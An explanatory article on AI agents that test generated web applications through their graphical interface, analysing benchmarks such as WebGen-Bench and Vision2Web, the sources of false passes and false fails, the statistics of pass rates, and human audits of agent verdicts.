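# Automated GUI testing agents as verifiers of generated software: what their pass rates measure and where false passes arise

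## How an agent tests a generated application

A GUI testing agent is an AI model that operates a running application through its graphical user interface (GUI), clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would, and then judges whether the application behaves as required. Researchers increasingly use such agents to grade other AI systems that generate code. A code-generation system consists of a language model and the framework that lets it create files and run commands. It receives a request in ordinary language, such as one for a website where people can advertise their skills, and writes the whole application. The testing agent, acting as the verifier, then works through a list of checks on the running application. The share of checks it marks as passed, called the pass rate, is the code-generation system's score.

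The score depends on both the system that wrote the application and the agent that tested it. The agent can lower the score by operating good software incorrectly, or raise it by passing software that doesn't work.

### Why fixed scripts break

Programmers have long automated this kind of testing with scripts. *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical script for a classified-ads site. The script waits until the search bar, an input field with the internal name "sPattern", appears on the page. It then clicks a link containing the word "Login" and fills in fields named "email" and "password". Every line depends on a locator, a reference that picks out one element by its name, its text or its position in the page's structure. When a developer renames the field, the script stops, often even though the site still works. *ReproBreak* (2026)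 cites an analysis of 1,065 broken tests across 453 versions of web applications that attributed 73.6% of the failures to fragile locators.

This problem is much worse with generated applications than with successive versions of one application, because systems that receive the same request share no page structure. One puts a search box on the front page, another puts it behind a button marked "Browse", and a third calls it a filter. A benchmark that runs sixteen systems on a hundred requests produces about 1,600 different websites, and a script written for one is of little use on another.

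FrontendBench, a 2025 benchmark of 148 prompts, avoids this problem by telling the code-generation system which element identifiers to use, so that ready-made scripts can find them. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) objects that real users do not write requests like that and that the method is still brittle. The objection seems right, though scripts do have the advantage of applying an explicit rule that anyone can inspect. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, calls static analysis and fixed test suites insufficient for front-end work, since bugs often appear only when a user clicks a button or resizes a window.

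An agent that looks at the screen can find the search box wherever it is, but the check then depends on a model's judgement.

### The loop, step by step

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this idea, and later projects have both borrowed from it and challenged it. To get realistic requests, the researchers browsed three platforms where clients advertise web-development jobs, chose twenty categories of application, and had forty computer science doctoral students propose specific projects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the projects into written instructions, and the researchers kept 101 of these for testing. They left out technical details to imitate customers who cannot program.

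GPT-4o also drafted the test cases, each of which pairs one operation in the application with its expected result. It was prompted to write small, single-purpose checks that together covered every requirement in the instruction and added none. Two doctoral students revised the drafts independently and settled their differences by discussion. The final set has 647 test cases, with 4 to 11 for each instruction. Of these, 339 test functions such as forms, logins and searches, 186 test the display of data and 122 test visual design. The expected result serves as the oracle, the testing term for whatever defines the correct outcome. Here it is an English sentence that the agent has to interpret.

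Before any test can run, the generated code has to become a working website. In the benchmark from *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026), software extracts the code from the model's output, puts it into a new project with a fixed structure, installs the necessary libraries, runs the build command and serves the resulting files to a browser. If any of these steps fails, the agent has no website to test.

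Lu and colleagues gave their test cases to WebVoyager, an existing web-browsing agent, instead of training their own tester. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed WebVoyager for errands on live websites, such as finding the price of a protection plan on Amazon. At each step the agent receives a screenshot on which a small program has drawn numbered boxes around the clickable elements, along with the text and type of each element. It writes a short thought and then names an action: click a numbered element, type into it, scroll, wait, go back, or answer. (The original agent could also jump to a search engine.) The browser carries out the action, and the agent gets a new screenshot. To keep the input manageable, the agent keeps only the three latest observations, along with the full history of its thoughts and actions.

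The agent's underlying model can be replaced. For example, He and colleagues mainly used GPT-4 with vision, while Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a cheaper model with openly available weights. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and step limit. A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at a test case, recorded as a sequence of screens and actions.

This design still depends partly on the page's structure. The program that draws the numbered boxes recognises clickable elements by their type, and He and colleagues write that it marks most of them. If a code-generation system builds a button in an unusual way, the button might get no number, and the agent would see it but have no direct way to click it.

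Chevrot and colleagues also distinguish completing a task from running a test. An agent completing a task may reach its goal by any route, while a tester has to follow the prescribed steps in order and check the result of each. WebGen-Bench reduces this problem by keeping every test case short. It handles the rest by prompting the agent to attempt the task as a user would, make several attempts if needed, and interact with the site at most 15 times. Allowing several attempts keeps one bad click from failing a working feature, but it also means that a feature that responds only on the third attempt can still earn full marks.

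The agent finishes by answering YES if it fully achieved the expected result, PARTIAL if it achieved only some aspects of it, or NO if it achieved none. If it reaches the limit without answering, a second prompt repeats the expected result and requires one of the same three answers. Because there is no "could not tell" option, a run in which the agent got lost still produces a verdict on the website.

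**Aggregate.** The score, which Lu and colleagues call accuracy, gives half credit for partial success:

accuracy = (number of YES + 0.5 × number of PARTIAL) / total number of test cases × 100%

For websites that DeepSeek-R1 generated in Bolt.diy, an open-source tool for generating web applications, the agent answered YES on 24.7% of test cases, PARTIAL on 6.2% and NO on 64.3%. PARTIAL counts as half, so the score is 24.7 + 3.1 = 27.8%. The remaining 4.8% of test cases belonged to websites that never started. These cases stay in the denominator and score zero.

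Counting test cases as failed when the site does not start can change how models rank. With OpenAI's o3-mini in the same tool, 38.6% of test cases fell to sites that failed to start, and the published score is 19.6%. Counting only the test cases whose site did start, o3-mini would score about 32% and DeepSeek-R1 about 29%, which reverses their order. I would not call either way of counting wrong, since a site that does not start is worthless to its owner, while the sites that do start may be the easier ones. But the published score does not separate sites that fail to start from sites that start and then fail a test.

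Later benchmarks keep the same loop but vary the details. Tsai and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still build on WebVoyager with a limit of 15 steps and the same half credit, and count build failures as NO. Wang and colleagues drop the middle verdict and allow only pass or fail. They also run tests in order of dependency and skip any whose prerequisite has failed, which avoids wasted effort such as testing a checkout when the shopping cart does not open. If the agent wrongly fails an early test, however, working features that depend on it go untested. The GLM-5 developers report separate rates for applications that build, individual checks that pass, and whole tasks that succeed. Their model's applications built successfully in 98.0% of cases, and the model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 on individual checks, but it fully completed 38.9% of plain HTML tasks against 52.2% for Claude.

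### One test from instruction to verdict

One of the 101 instructions asks for a skill-sharing platform where users can create profiles, add skills and certifications, browse and contact other users, and search for people by their skills and certifications. It also asks for a cornsilk (pale yellow) background and peru (light brown) interactive elements.

One test case for this instruction covers the search function. The agent must search for a user by a specific skill, and the expected result is a list of users who have that skill in their profiles. The test case does not name a skill, so the agent has to pick one.

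In one published run, the search bar was already on the screen. The agent typed "React", the name of a programming library, and the page showed a single user, whose profile listed React. The agent answered YES after that one action.

In another run of the same test case, the site had a different front page, and the agent first had to click "Browse Skills" to reach a search bar. It typed "Python", but the page still showed professionals without Python among their skills. The agent waited, then scrolled down and found a professional with that skill, Sam Wilson. It noted that the search might not be filtering correctly and answered PARTIAL.

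One strength of the method is that the same English sentence worked on both sites, even though they had different routes to the search function. A script would have needed rewriting. The second verdict is harder to defend. If Sam Wilson was on the page from the start, the search may have done nothing and still earned half a point. The agent could have checked by typing a nonsense word and seeing whether the list changed. It had steps left, but the prompt didn't include this check.

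### What it cost and what it found

Lu and colleagues justify using an agent mainly by its speed and lower price. They estimate that a person needs at least 60 seconds per test case, so testing one code-generation system by hand on all 647 cases would take about 10.8 hours and cost about $378. At the same rate, the sixteen combinations of model and framework they tested would take more than 170 hours and cost about $6,000. A developer who wants to test every new version of a system would have to pay for another pass each time.

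*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case based on working time. Three experts spent an estimated 86.5 hours judging the output of three coding systems on 55 tasks, including time spent debating to reach a consensus. Using an agent instead saved about 97.7% of the time and 97.6% of the cost. The tasks involved AI development, so the figures apply only roughly to websites. The cost saving seems to me the weaker part of the argument, since a few hundred dollars is little for an AI laboratory. Waiting more than a working day for every result is a more serious obstacle.

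The first results, from 2025, are now dated. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1 in Bolt.diy, scored the 27.8% worked out above, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.4%. Lu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had scored 9.5%, on 600 recorded sessions in which another model had built websites, keeping only sessions whose site GPT-4o had rated at least 3 out of 5 for appearance. The trained model scored 38.2%. They used the testing agent's verdicts only to measure the result, not to select training sessions. To check the agent, they also had people repeat the tests for three of the systems.

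### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false pass is a pass given to a broken or missing feature, and a false fail is a fail given to a working one. In the score, a PARTIAL counts as half a false pass if the feature is completely broken and half a false fail if it works.

The false-pass rate is the share of broken features that the agent passes. It is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are false. Suppose an application has 100 features, of which 80 are broken, and the agent passes 8 of the broken ones and 18 of the 20 that work. Its false-pass rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, but 8 of its 26 passes, or 31%, are false. If the agent's error rates stay the same, the share of its passes that are false rises as more features are broken.

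Papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but they do not all define them the same way. Chevrot and colleagues treat a failing test as positive, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to re-examine failed tests, treats a pass as positive.

| | Broken feature, agent passes it | Working feature, agent fails it |
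|---|---|---|
| Plain name | false pass | false fail |
| Chevrot and colleagues | false negative | false positive |
| Hong and colleagues | false positive | false negative |

When Hong and colleagues report that their method recovers many false negatives, they mean that it passes working features that had been wrongly failed. A reader used to Chevrot and colleagues' terminology would think it catches missed bugs.

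### Where an error can enter

An agent can form a wrong impression of an application at any of four stages: choosing tests, executing them, observing the results and judging them. Hong and colleagues list misplaced clicks, incomplete views of the page, faulty reasoning and unstable software as causes of failed runs. Their list covers only what happens once a test case exists, so it leaves out errors in choosing tests.

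If no test case covers a requirement, an application can fail it without lowering its score. Lu and colleagues state that their manual review ensured that the test cases in WebGen-Bench cover all requirements, but Tsai and colleagues write that many go unchecked. For example, the instruction for the skill-sharing site asks for search by skills and by certifications, but the test case described above covers only skills. The agent also chooses some of what is tested, and here it chose to search only for "React".

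In an execution error, the agent fails to carry out an operation, and the failure is counted against the application. In one run published by Lu and colleagues, the agent had to fill in a checkout page and submit the order. It repeatedly failed to enter the card number, never submitted the order, and answered PARTIAL. That verdict lowered the site's score, although the agent's own explanation suggests that the problem was its failure to type.

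A tight step limit causes similar problems. Tsai and colleagues compared their agent with human judges on the same 100 samples at limits of 5, 10 and 15 steps. Agreement rose from 80.0% to 84.0% and then 86.7%, while disagreements due to running out of steps fell from 6.7% of samples to none. Failures to locate the right element rose from 3.3% to 9.0%, perhaps because longer runs reach the harder parts of a page. They classify every disagreement as running out of steps, a failed interaction or a failure to locate an element. This scheme has no category for an agent that did everything properly and then drew the wrong conclusion, so it does not measure how common that error is.

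An agent may act correctly and still miss the evidence. A screenshot shows only the visible part of a page, and a message that lasts only a second may appear and disappear between two screenshots. Slow updates are also hard to detect. In one WebGen-Bench test, the agent had to determine whether a dashboard showed power consumption in real time. It saw a reading of 2.8 kW, waited, saw 2.8 kW again, waited once more and answered NO. That answer may well be correct, but a display that refreshes once a minute could have looked the same.

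*Judgement.* The agent can also reach the relevant screens and misjudge them. In another published test, it has to send an email. The expected result is that the email goes out, a confirmation message appears, and the email is then in the sent folder. After pressing "Send", the agent wrote that it still had to verify the confirmation message and the folder. It opened the folder, found the email and answered YES, but its recorded reasoning never mentions seeing a confirmation. One may have appeared, but the agent gave full marks without establishing that. On a different site, with a form for sharing ideas, it answered PARTIAL, and the faults it listed included a missing confirmation message and the absence of the idea itself.

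## What a pass and a fail can prove

In a single run, the agent sees only a few of the screens an application can show and has to judge the feature from those. Whether they are enough to show that the feature works or fails depends on the requirement and on how well the expected result captures it.

### A run as one path through a graph

Hong and colleagues model the application as a graph. Each node is a state of the interface, such as an empty inbox or an inbox with one email. Each edge is an action, such as a click, that leads from one state to another. A test case checks whether a user can get from the starting state to at least one state that satisfies the expected result. A run is one path through the graph, and the agent sees only the screens along that path.

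A pass therefore proves more than a fail. A run that ends in a goal state proves that the goal is reachable, and Hong and colleagues call such a run a "reachability witness". If the run ends somewhere else, it rules out only the path it took, since another path may still lead to the goal.

In one of their cases, the agent had to download a résumé from a portfolio site. It tried the download button, the keyboard shortcut for saving, a "More actions" menu and a right-click, but no download started. A reasonable person might have reported a bug at that point, but "Download Resume" opened the document in a PDF viewer, and an icon in the viewer opened the save dialog. One successful download was enough to show that the feature existed, even after four failed attempts. On another site, for experimenting with animations, the pause button seemed broken because each animation ended before the agent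 could press it. The button worked once the agent set the animation to repeat forever.

Failures along several different routes are evidence of a defect. In a video-clipping application, the agent could not test the timeline because the upload button did not respond. It then scrolled in search of a sample video and tried the keyboard, hovering and double-clicking, all without success. A real defect is then the likelier explanation, though not a certain one. Repeating the same attempt provides weaker evidence. Suppose an agent wrongly fails a working feature 30% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would do so three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But an agent that misreads a button once will often misread it again, so the true figure could be much closer to 30%.

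The argument for trusting a pass holds only if the agent actually reached the goal state. Hong and colleagues list premature conclusions among agents' errors, and their scoring allows for apparent successes in broken software. Yet their procedure re-examines only fails and accepts a first pass unchecked, so it can correct false fails but not false passes.

### Requirements that cover every case

Many requirements do not fit the reachability model. "Only the owner can delete a document" applies to every user, and "totals are always right" applies to every invoice, so finding one case where the requirement holds doesn't establish either.

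Logicians have a precise way to put this. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking*, use two kinds of formula to specify circuits and communication protocols:

- EF f: on some path there is a state where f holds.
- AG f: on every path, f holds in every state.

EF f is an existential requirement, so one path to a state where f holds proves it. AG f is universal, so one path to a state where f does not hold refutes it, but a path where f always holds does not prove it. AG f is therefore false exactly when EF (not f) is true. Model checking, which Clarke and colleagues work on, can prove universal requirements because it searches the whole graph, which an agent limited to 15 steps in an application it has never seen cannot do.

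Suppose a site requires that only a document's owner can delete it. The obvious test logs in as the owner, deletes a document and checks that it has gone. This shows that the owner can delete it, which is the existential half of the requirement, but the test would also pass on a site where anyone can delete anything. A more useful test logs in as a second user and tries to delete the owner's document. If the document disappears, the site violates the requirement, however many other runs pass. If the document stays, the test shows only that this attempt failed. The second user might still succeed by another route, such as typing the address of the deletion page directly.

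Execution errors also have the opposite effect when a requirement is universal. An agent that keeps missing the delete button will wrongly fail the site on the first test. On the second test, the same misses look like evidence that the permissions work, so the agent will wrongly pass a site that has no permissions. Whether execution errors make an agent too strict or too lenient therefore depends partly on the test cases it receives.

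Calculations raise a similar problem. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents can find planted defects, describes a Roman numeral converter that turns 42 into XLI, which is 41, and 421 into CDXX, which is 420. Both outputs lack a final I. If that is the whole fault, the converter is wrong for exactly the numbers that end in 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 or 8, so a tester who tries only 10 or 50 will see nothing wrong. Rarer faults are much easier to miss. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, a hundred random inputs will still miss it 37% of the time, and a short test case may try only one.

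A test path that triggers a bug reveals it only if the agent recognises the output as wrong. One agent entered 421 into this converter, got CDXX instead of CDXXI, noted that it "works normally" and moved on.

In the skill search from the previous section, the expected result was that everyone listed would have the skill. If the search for "Python" had finished, anyone still shown without that skill was a counterexample. The agent instead interpreted the requirement as at least one person having the skill, and awarded half a point for a single match.

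A case from Hong and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice. In an application for allocating office tasks, the dashboard reported six tasks but the "All Tasks" list showed only four. A later run used the status filters instead and found one task not started, three in progress and two completed, for a total of six. Hong and colleagues treat counting the list's rows as a failed way of verifying the total, which is fair if the question is whether the dashboard's total is right. But an "All Tasks" list that shows four of six tasks may itself be a defect, unless the other two were further down the page, and the filter results don't show whether they were.

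Requirements about waiting are also difficult to verify. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually happens. A safety violation occurs at an identifiable moment in the run, so the agent can in principle point to it. With a liveness property, the good thing could still happen after the agent stops watching. The requirement that the dashboard show power consumption in real time is close to a liveness property. Its test case gave no time limit, so no wait was long enough to prove the display broken. A five-second limit would give the agent something definite to observe, but the agent would also need to know that the true consumption had changed in that time.

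### The oracle problem

So far we have assumed that the expected result correctly states what the feature should do, but often it does not. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "the oracle problem" to mean the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Making a program do something is usually easier than determining whether it did the right thing.

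Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no real oracle can be both. An unsound oracle produces false passes, and an incomplete one produces false fails.

A test for a contact form might have the expected result "a confirmation appears after the user submits the form". If the code-generation system wrote a page that displays "Message sent" whenever someone clicks the button and then discards the message, the agent fills in the form, clicks, sees the confirmation and answers YES. That answer is correct because the run proves that the state with the confirmation is reachable in the graph, even though the form never delivers a message.

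Better agents do not fix this, because the fault is in the test case. A stronger expected result would also require the message to appear in the site owner's inbox. But added detail can also cause false failures. If the test case requires a green banner with the words "Message sent", a careful agent will fail a working site that displays "Thank you, we'll be in touch".

Weak expected results seem especially likely to let faulty generated applications pass, since displaying a success message takes far less code than storing and delivering something. In GUITAR-Bench, Wang and colleagues call a related type of defect "far" if the application looks fine on the screen where the user triggers the fault and goes wrong only on a later one. An agent that stops at the first confirmation cannot detect such a defect, however accurately it reads the screen.

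When the expected result does not specify some behavior, the agent judges it by its own idea of what is normal. In another GUITAR-Bench application, a planted defect kept a dialog for creating items open after the user had created one. The agent noticed this but assumed that the developer had intended it, so that users could create several items in a row. Such an explanation is dangerous because it is plausible, and most faults can be interpreted as features in some way.

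The survey by Barr and colleagues describes a partial remedy called metamorphic testing, which checks a known relationship between several results when nobody knows what a single result should be. The tester may not know who has which skill, but the skill search should never return more people than the unfiltered list, and a nonsense word should return nobody. Deleting one task should lower the total by one. Checks like these would catch a search box that does nothing and a form that discards its contents, but they add a few steps to each test.

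Repeating the test is a weaker remedy. Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which gives the right answer with a probability clearly above one half. A tester can reach any desired confidence by sampling it often enough, if its errors vary from run to run. The contact form will get a false pass every time, so a majority vote over ten runs would still be wrong but would look more reliable.

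### From single verdicts to a pass rate

A benchmark adds up hundreds of verdicts, and the effect of the errors on the total follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of features that work, s the chance that the agent passes a working feature, and f the chance that it passes a broken one. The f here is the false-pass rate, and 1 − s is the corresponding rate of false fails. Passes come from two places. Working features contribute p × s, and broken features contribute (1 − p) × f. The expected pass rate q is the sum:

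q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With partial credit the formula still holds, if s and f stand for the average credit that working and broken features receive.

Realistic values are s = 0.70 and f = 0.19, which follow from the results that *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports for one testing agent on labelled cases. The example below applies these values to 1,000 features from a good code-generation system and 1,000 from a poor one.

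| | Good system (p = 0.9) | Poor system (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Working features, passed | 630 | 140 |
| Working features, failed | 270 | 60 |
| Broken features, passed | 19 | 152 |
| Broken features, failed | 81 | 648 |
| Pass rate q | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Share of passes that are false | 3% | 52% |
| Share of fails that are false | 77% | 8% |

Although the agent is equally accurate in both columns, a pass is almost always right for the good system but right slightly less than half the time for the poor one. Fails are more reliable for the poor system. About three in four of the good system's fails concern features that work, so a developer who sent them back for repair would mostly be asking for changes to working code.

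The raw score also squeezes every system into a narrower range. With these values, a system whose features all work scores 70%, and one whose features are all broken scores 19%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for language models that grade written answers, and they show that the score is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. It is exactly right at one point only:

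p = f / (1 − s + f)

For the agent above, the measured pass rate equals the true rate at 0.19 / 0.49, or about 39%. A more lenient judge raises this point. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, every system with a true rate below 75% gets a score that is too high.

Differences between systems shrink too. If two systems have true shares p₁ and p₂ and the agent has the same s and f for both, subtracting one formula from the other leaves

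q₁ − q₂ = (s − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

In the table, a true gap of 70 percentage points becomes an observed gap of about 36, since s − f is 0.51. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5. An agent that passed everything would have s = f = 1, and every observed gap would be zero. Anyone who knows s and f can also estimate p by solving the formula for it.

All this assumes that s and f are the same for both systems, which is a strong assumption. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f separately for two models that answered exam questions, with a third model grading the answers. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the difference could have been due to chance. The figures do not carry over to GUI testing,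 because the judge graded written answers rather than applications, but nothing about GUI testing makes the assumption safer.

The false-pass rate f can be expected to differ between systems, because an application that never starts cannot receive a false pass. Suppose two systems each get half of their features right, and the agent passes 70% of the working features in both (s = 0.70). If all of the first system's broken features are in applications that do not start, f is zero and the system scores 35%. If all of the second system's broken features are in running applications, where the agent passes 19% of them, that system scores 44.5%. The second system scores 9.5 points higher, although both got the same share of features right.

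The value f = 0.19 may also be too low. It comes from cases that people labelled by whether the application met the stated expected result, so it leaves out false passes caused by weak expected results, like the one for the contact form. Suppose that 10% of broken features satisfy their expected result anyway. These look like working features to the agent, so it passes them at the rate s. The overall false-pass rate becomes 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.24, and the share of the poor system's passes that are false rises from 52% to 58%.

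### When every check must pass

Some scores count an application as a success only if the agent passes all its checks. This matches what a customer wants, since a shop with a broken checkout is of little use. But it multiplies the agent's errors. Take an application with 28 checks in which everything works, and a much better agent than the one above, with s = 0.95. If its errors are independent, the chance that the perfect application gets through is

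0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24

The agent rejects about three out of four flawless applications. It would need an s of about 0.996 to pass 90% of them. With an s of 0.70, it would pass about one in 22,000.

The result also depends on the checklist's length. If WebGen-Bench used an all-or-nothing rule, a perfect application would pass 81% of the time with the shortest checklist (4 test cases) and 57% of the time with the longest (11 test cases).

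The formula assumes that the agent's errors are independent. If they cluster, for example because the agent cannot operate a certain kind of date picker, applications without date pickers will pass much more often than the formula suggests. With the same average s, as many as 95% of perfect applications could pass.

The rule works better as a filter than as a measure of quality. With s still at 0.95 and f at 0.19, an application with one of its 28 features broken passes 4.8% of the time, a fifth as often as a perfect one. That is useful, but if applications with one fault are five times as common as perfect ones, the two groups will produce equal numbers of passes.

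Retrying each failed check once lets more perfect applications pass. If the two tries are independent, s rises to 0.9975 and 93% of perfect applications pass. But checks on broken features are retried too, so f rises from 0.19 to 0.34, and 32% of applications with one fault now pass. Perfect applications were five times as likely to pass as those with one fault, and with retries they are only about three times as likely.

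## Audits in which people repeat the agent's tests

The formulas in the previous section use s, the chance that an agent passes a working feature, and f, the chance that it passes a broken one. Benchmark makers rarely publish either number. Instead they run an audit, in which people judge some of the same test cases on the same applications, and report how often their verdicts match the agent's. The human verdict counts as the truth, which is reasonable for a broken login but less so for a colour scheme. An audit doesn't check the test cases themselves, so it cannot detect a requirement that no test covers, or an expected result as weak as the one for the contact form.

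### Errors that cancel

Lu and colleagues audited WebGen-Bench by having people judge all 647 test cases on the websites that each of three models had built in Bolt.diy, for a total of 1,941 verdicts. They chose these models because their scores were high and close together. Three testers labelled every case independently, and when they disagreed, a fourth re-examined the case and chose the final label.

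| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the agent | 26.4% | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Score from people | 26.0% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Matching verdicts | 90.3% | 86.1% | 94.4% |

The agent's total scores are closer to those of the people who repeated its tests than the individual verdicts are. For DeepSeek-R1, 13.9% of the verdicts differ (about 90 of 647), but the two scores are only 2.3 percentage points apart. If each of those disagreements had lowered the model's score by even half a credit, the score would have dropped by about 7 points, so many of them must have raised it instead.

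This cancellation helps anyone who only wants the total but, as the previous section showed, it is complete at only one share of working features. For example, an agent with s = 0.80 and f = 0.07 reports almost exactly the right total when 26% of a system's features work, and about 90% of its verdicts are correct. If 80% of the features worked, the same agent would report 65%.

The agent can misjudge the difference between two systems even when its total for each looks accurate. DeepSeek-R1 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.1 points according to people but only 1.4 according to the agent, which gets the order right but misses about two thirds of the gap. The agent slightly overstates the gap between Claude and DeepSeek-V3, at 5.6 points instead of 4.7. Constant error rates could only have shrunk the gaps, so the agent's s and f probably differed between systems. Chance may explain part of this,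 since 40 to 90 errors per system can move a gap by a point or two.

The published totals also limit how many false passes there could have been. On DeepSeek-R1's sites, the agent answered YES about 160 times and people about 181 times, so the cases where only people answered YES must outnumber the cases where only the agent did by about 21. Since there were 90 disagreements in all, the agent gave at most about 34 undeserved YES verdicts. Anywhere from 0% to 21% of its YES verdicts could therefore have been too generous, and only a table pairing the agent's verdicts with people's would narrow that range.

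### What raw agreement hides

Of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 produced the worst websites, and its websites were also where the agent and people agreed most often. This is partly because people gave no credit to 76.5% of its test cases, and many of those failures were presumably easy to recognise. An agent that answered NO every time, without opening a browser, would have agreed with people 76.5% of the time.

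Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Multiplying the two judges' shares for each verdict and adding up the products gives p_e. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Lu and colleagues do not report kappa, but their published rates are enough to calculate it with one assumption. The YES, PARTIAL and NO rates do not add up to 100%. For the agent, the remainder is the share of test cases whose site never started: 5.7%, 4.8% and 3.1% for the three systems in the order of the table. For people, the remainder is 11.5%, 9.6% and 6.2%. These figures are almost exactly double, which looks like an arithmetic slip, perhaps from subtracting the failed starts twice. The calculation here counts the whole remainder as NO, since those cases earn no credit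 either way. For DeepSeek-R1 this gives

p_e = 0.247 × 0.280 + 0.062 × 0.043 + 0.691 × 0.677 = 0.54

κ = (0.861 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.70

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that people marked YES | 22.4% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Matches from always answering NO | 70.5% | 67.7% | 76.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Treating the remainder as a fourth verdict instead would raise the values to 0.83, 0.75 and 0.87, so the assumption matters little. The agent clearly did much better than chance, but both agreement and kappa fall as the share of working features rises. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, though this is the pattern to expect from an agent that makes most of its mistakes on working features.

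The agreement rate also counts the agent as wrong when it answers PARTIAL and people answer YES, just as if it had answered NO. For DeepSeek-R1, the agent gave about 40 PARTIAL verdicts and people gave about 28. Depending on how many of these coincide, between 12 and 68 of the 90 disagreements involve a PARTIAL. The disagreements behind the 86.1% agreement rate could therefore be mostly small differences of opinion or mostly flat contradictions.

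### Agents with more guidance or more access

WebGen-Bench gives the testing agent a short instruction and lets it work out the steps. He, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision2Web* that this freedom makes results hard to reproduce. Their benchmark gives the code-generation system pictures of the pages it should build, and written requirements for the harder tasks. Each test is a workflow, a series of nodes that the testing agent works through in one browser session. Every node that tests a function has an objective, actions to take and conditions to validate.

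One workflow tests a discussion forum. The agent logs in with the phone number 12345678 and opens the page for writing a post. It enters "Test topic" as the title, chooses "Homes" from a menu and selects a sub-topic. Then it presses "Submit" with the content field still empty, and the node passes only if the site refuses the post and shows an error. Finally the agent fills in the text, submits again, and checks that the new page shows the same title and text.

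These are better tests than "check that users can post". The node with the empty field catches a site that accepts anything, and the last one requires the post itself to appear, not just a success message. The agent follows WebVoyager's procedure and uses the GLM-4.6V model. It gets a screenshot of the full page as well as the visible part, so it is less likely to miss something further down.

The guidance has drawbacks, however. An instruction to click "Log in" in the navigation bar requires the site to have such a button, which is fair only because the code-generation system saw the pictures. Since the nodes share a session, an agent that cannot log in may fail all the nodes that follow. The researchers limit this by putting separate functions, such as the shopping cart and the checkout, in separate workflows.

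In an audit by He, Hong and colleagues, annotators checked every node in about 100 workflows sampled from 64 tasks. They found that the agent had judged 218 of 250 nodes (87.2%) correctly. The margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points in either direction, and probably larger because errors within a workflow are likely to be related. The researchers attribute most of the mistakes to faulty reasoning by the model and expect better models to make fewer, although using a different model barely changed their overall functional score.

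The audit does not report how many of the 32 wrong verdicts were false passes. If half of the 250 nodes worked, 87.2% accuracy would be consistent with a false-pass rate anywhere from zero, if all 32 errors were false fails, to 26% of the defective nodes, if all were false passes.

*GLM-5* gives its judge more access instead of more guidance. The judge is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the browser-automation tool Playwright. For each checklist item, it reads the application's source code, operates the live interface, inspects the terminal output and gives a pass or a fail. Such a judge could catch the contact form that discards its messages, because the code contains nothing that stores them. But reading the code can also lead to false passes. Code for a button can look correct and still fail when someone presses it, and a judge that has already read the code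 may not test the button thoroughly.

Human experts independently scored 130 of the checklist items, and their verdicts matched the judge's on 94%. The eight or so disagreements were mostly about visual quality rather than whether something worked. This is encouraging, but if about three quarters of the items passed, as in *GLM-5*'s own results, only about 33 were broken. Two or three missed defects would then change the estimated false-pass rate by 6 to 9 percentage points.

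The developers also had the judge and the experts rank eight models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.857. With eight models, that could mean that one model was three places out of position and three others were each one place out. Someone choosing between models ranked next to each other would want a closer match.

### Which way the errors lean

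Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, audited a testing agent called AppEvalPilot and published enough to estimate the direction of its errors. The agent works in three stages:

- **Writing the tests.** A language model turns the user's requirements into 15 to 20 test cases, with instructions to concentrate on functions and leave appearance aside.
- **Running them.** The agent controls the mouse and keyboard through short Python scripts. It sees screenshots and also reads the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers use.
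- **Judging the results.** The agent reports a result and its evidence for each test case. A separate prompt then compares that report with the test case and answers "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". Uncertain cases count as fails.

Some of the instructions can lead to mistakes. They allow the agent to assume that similar links work once it has checked one, which is an obvious source of false passes. They also require it to conclude that a function is missing if an operation doesn't produce the expected result, even though the agent may have clicked in the wrong place. The final prompt uses the agent's report as ground truth, so it cannot correct anything the agent misread.

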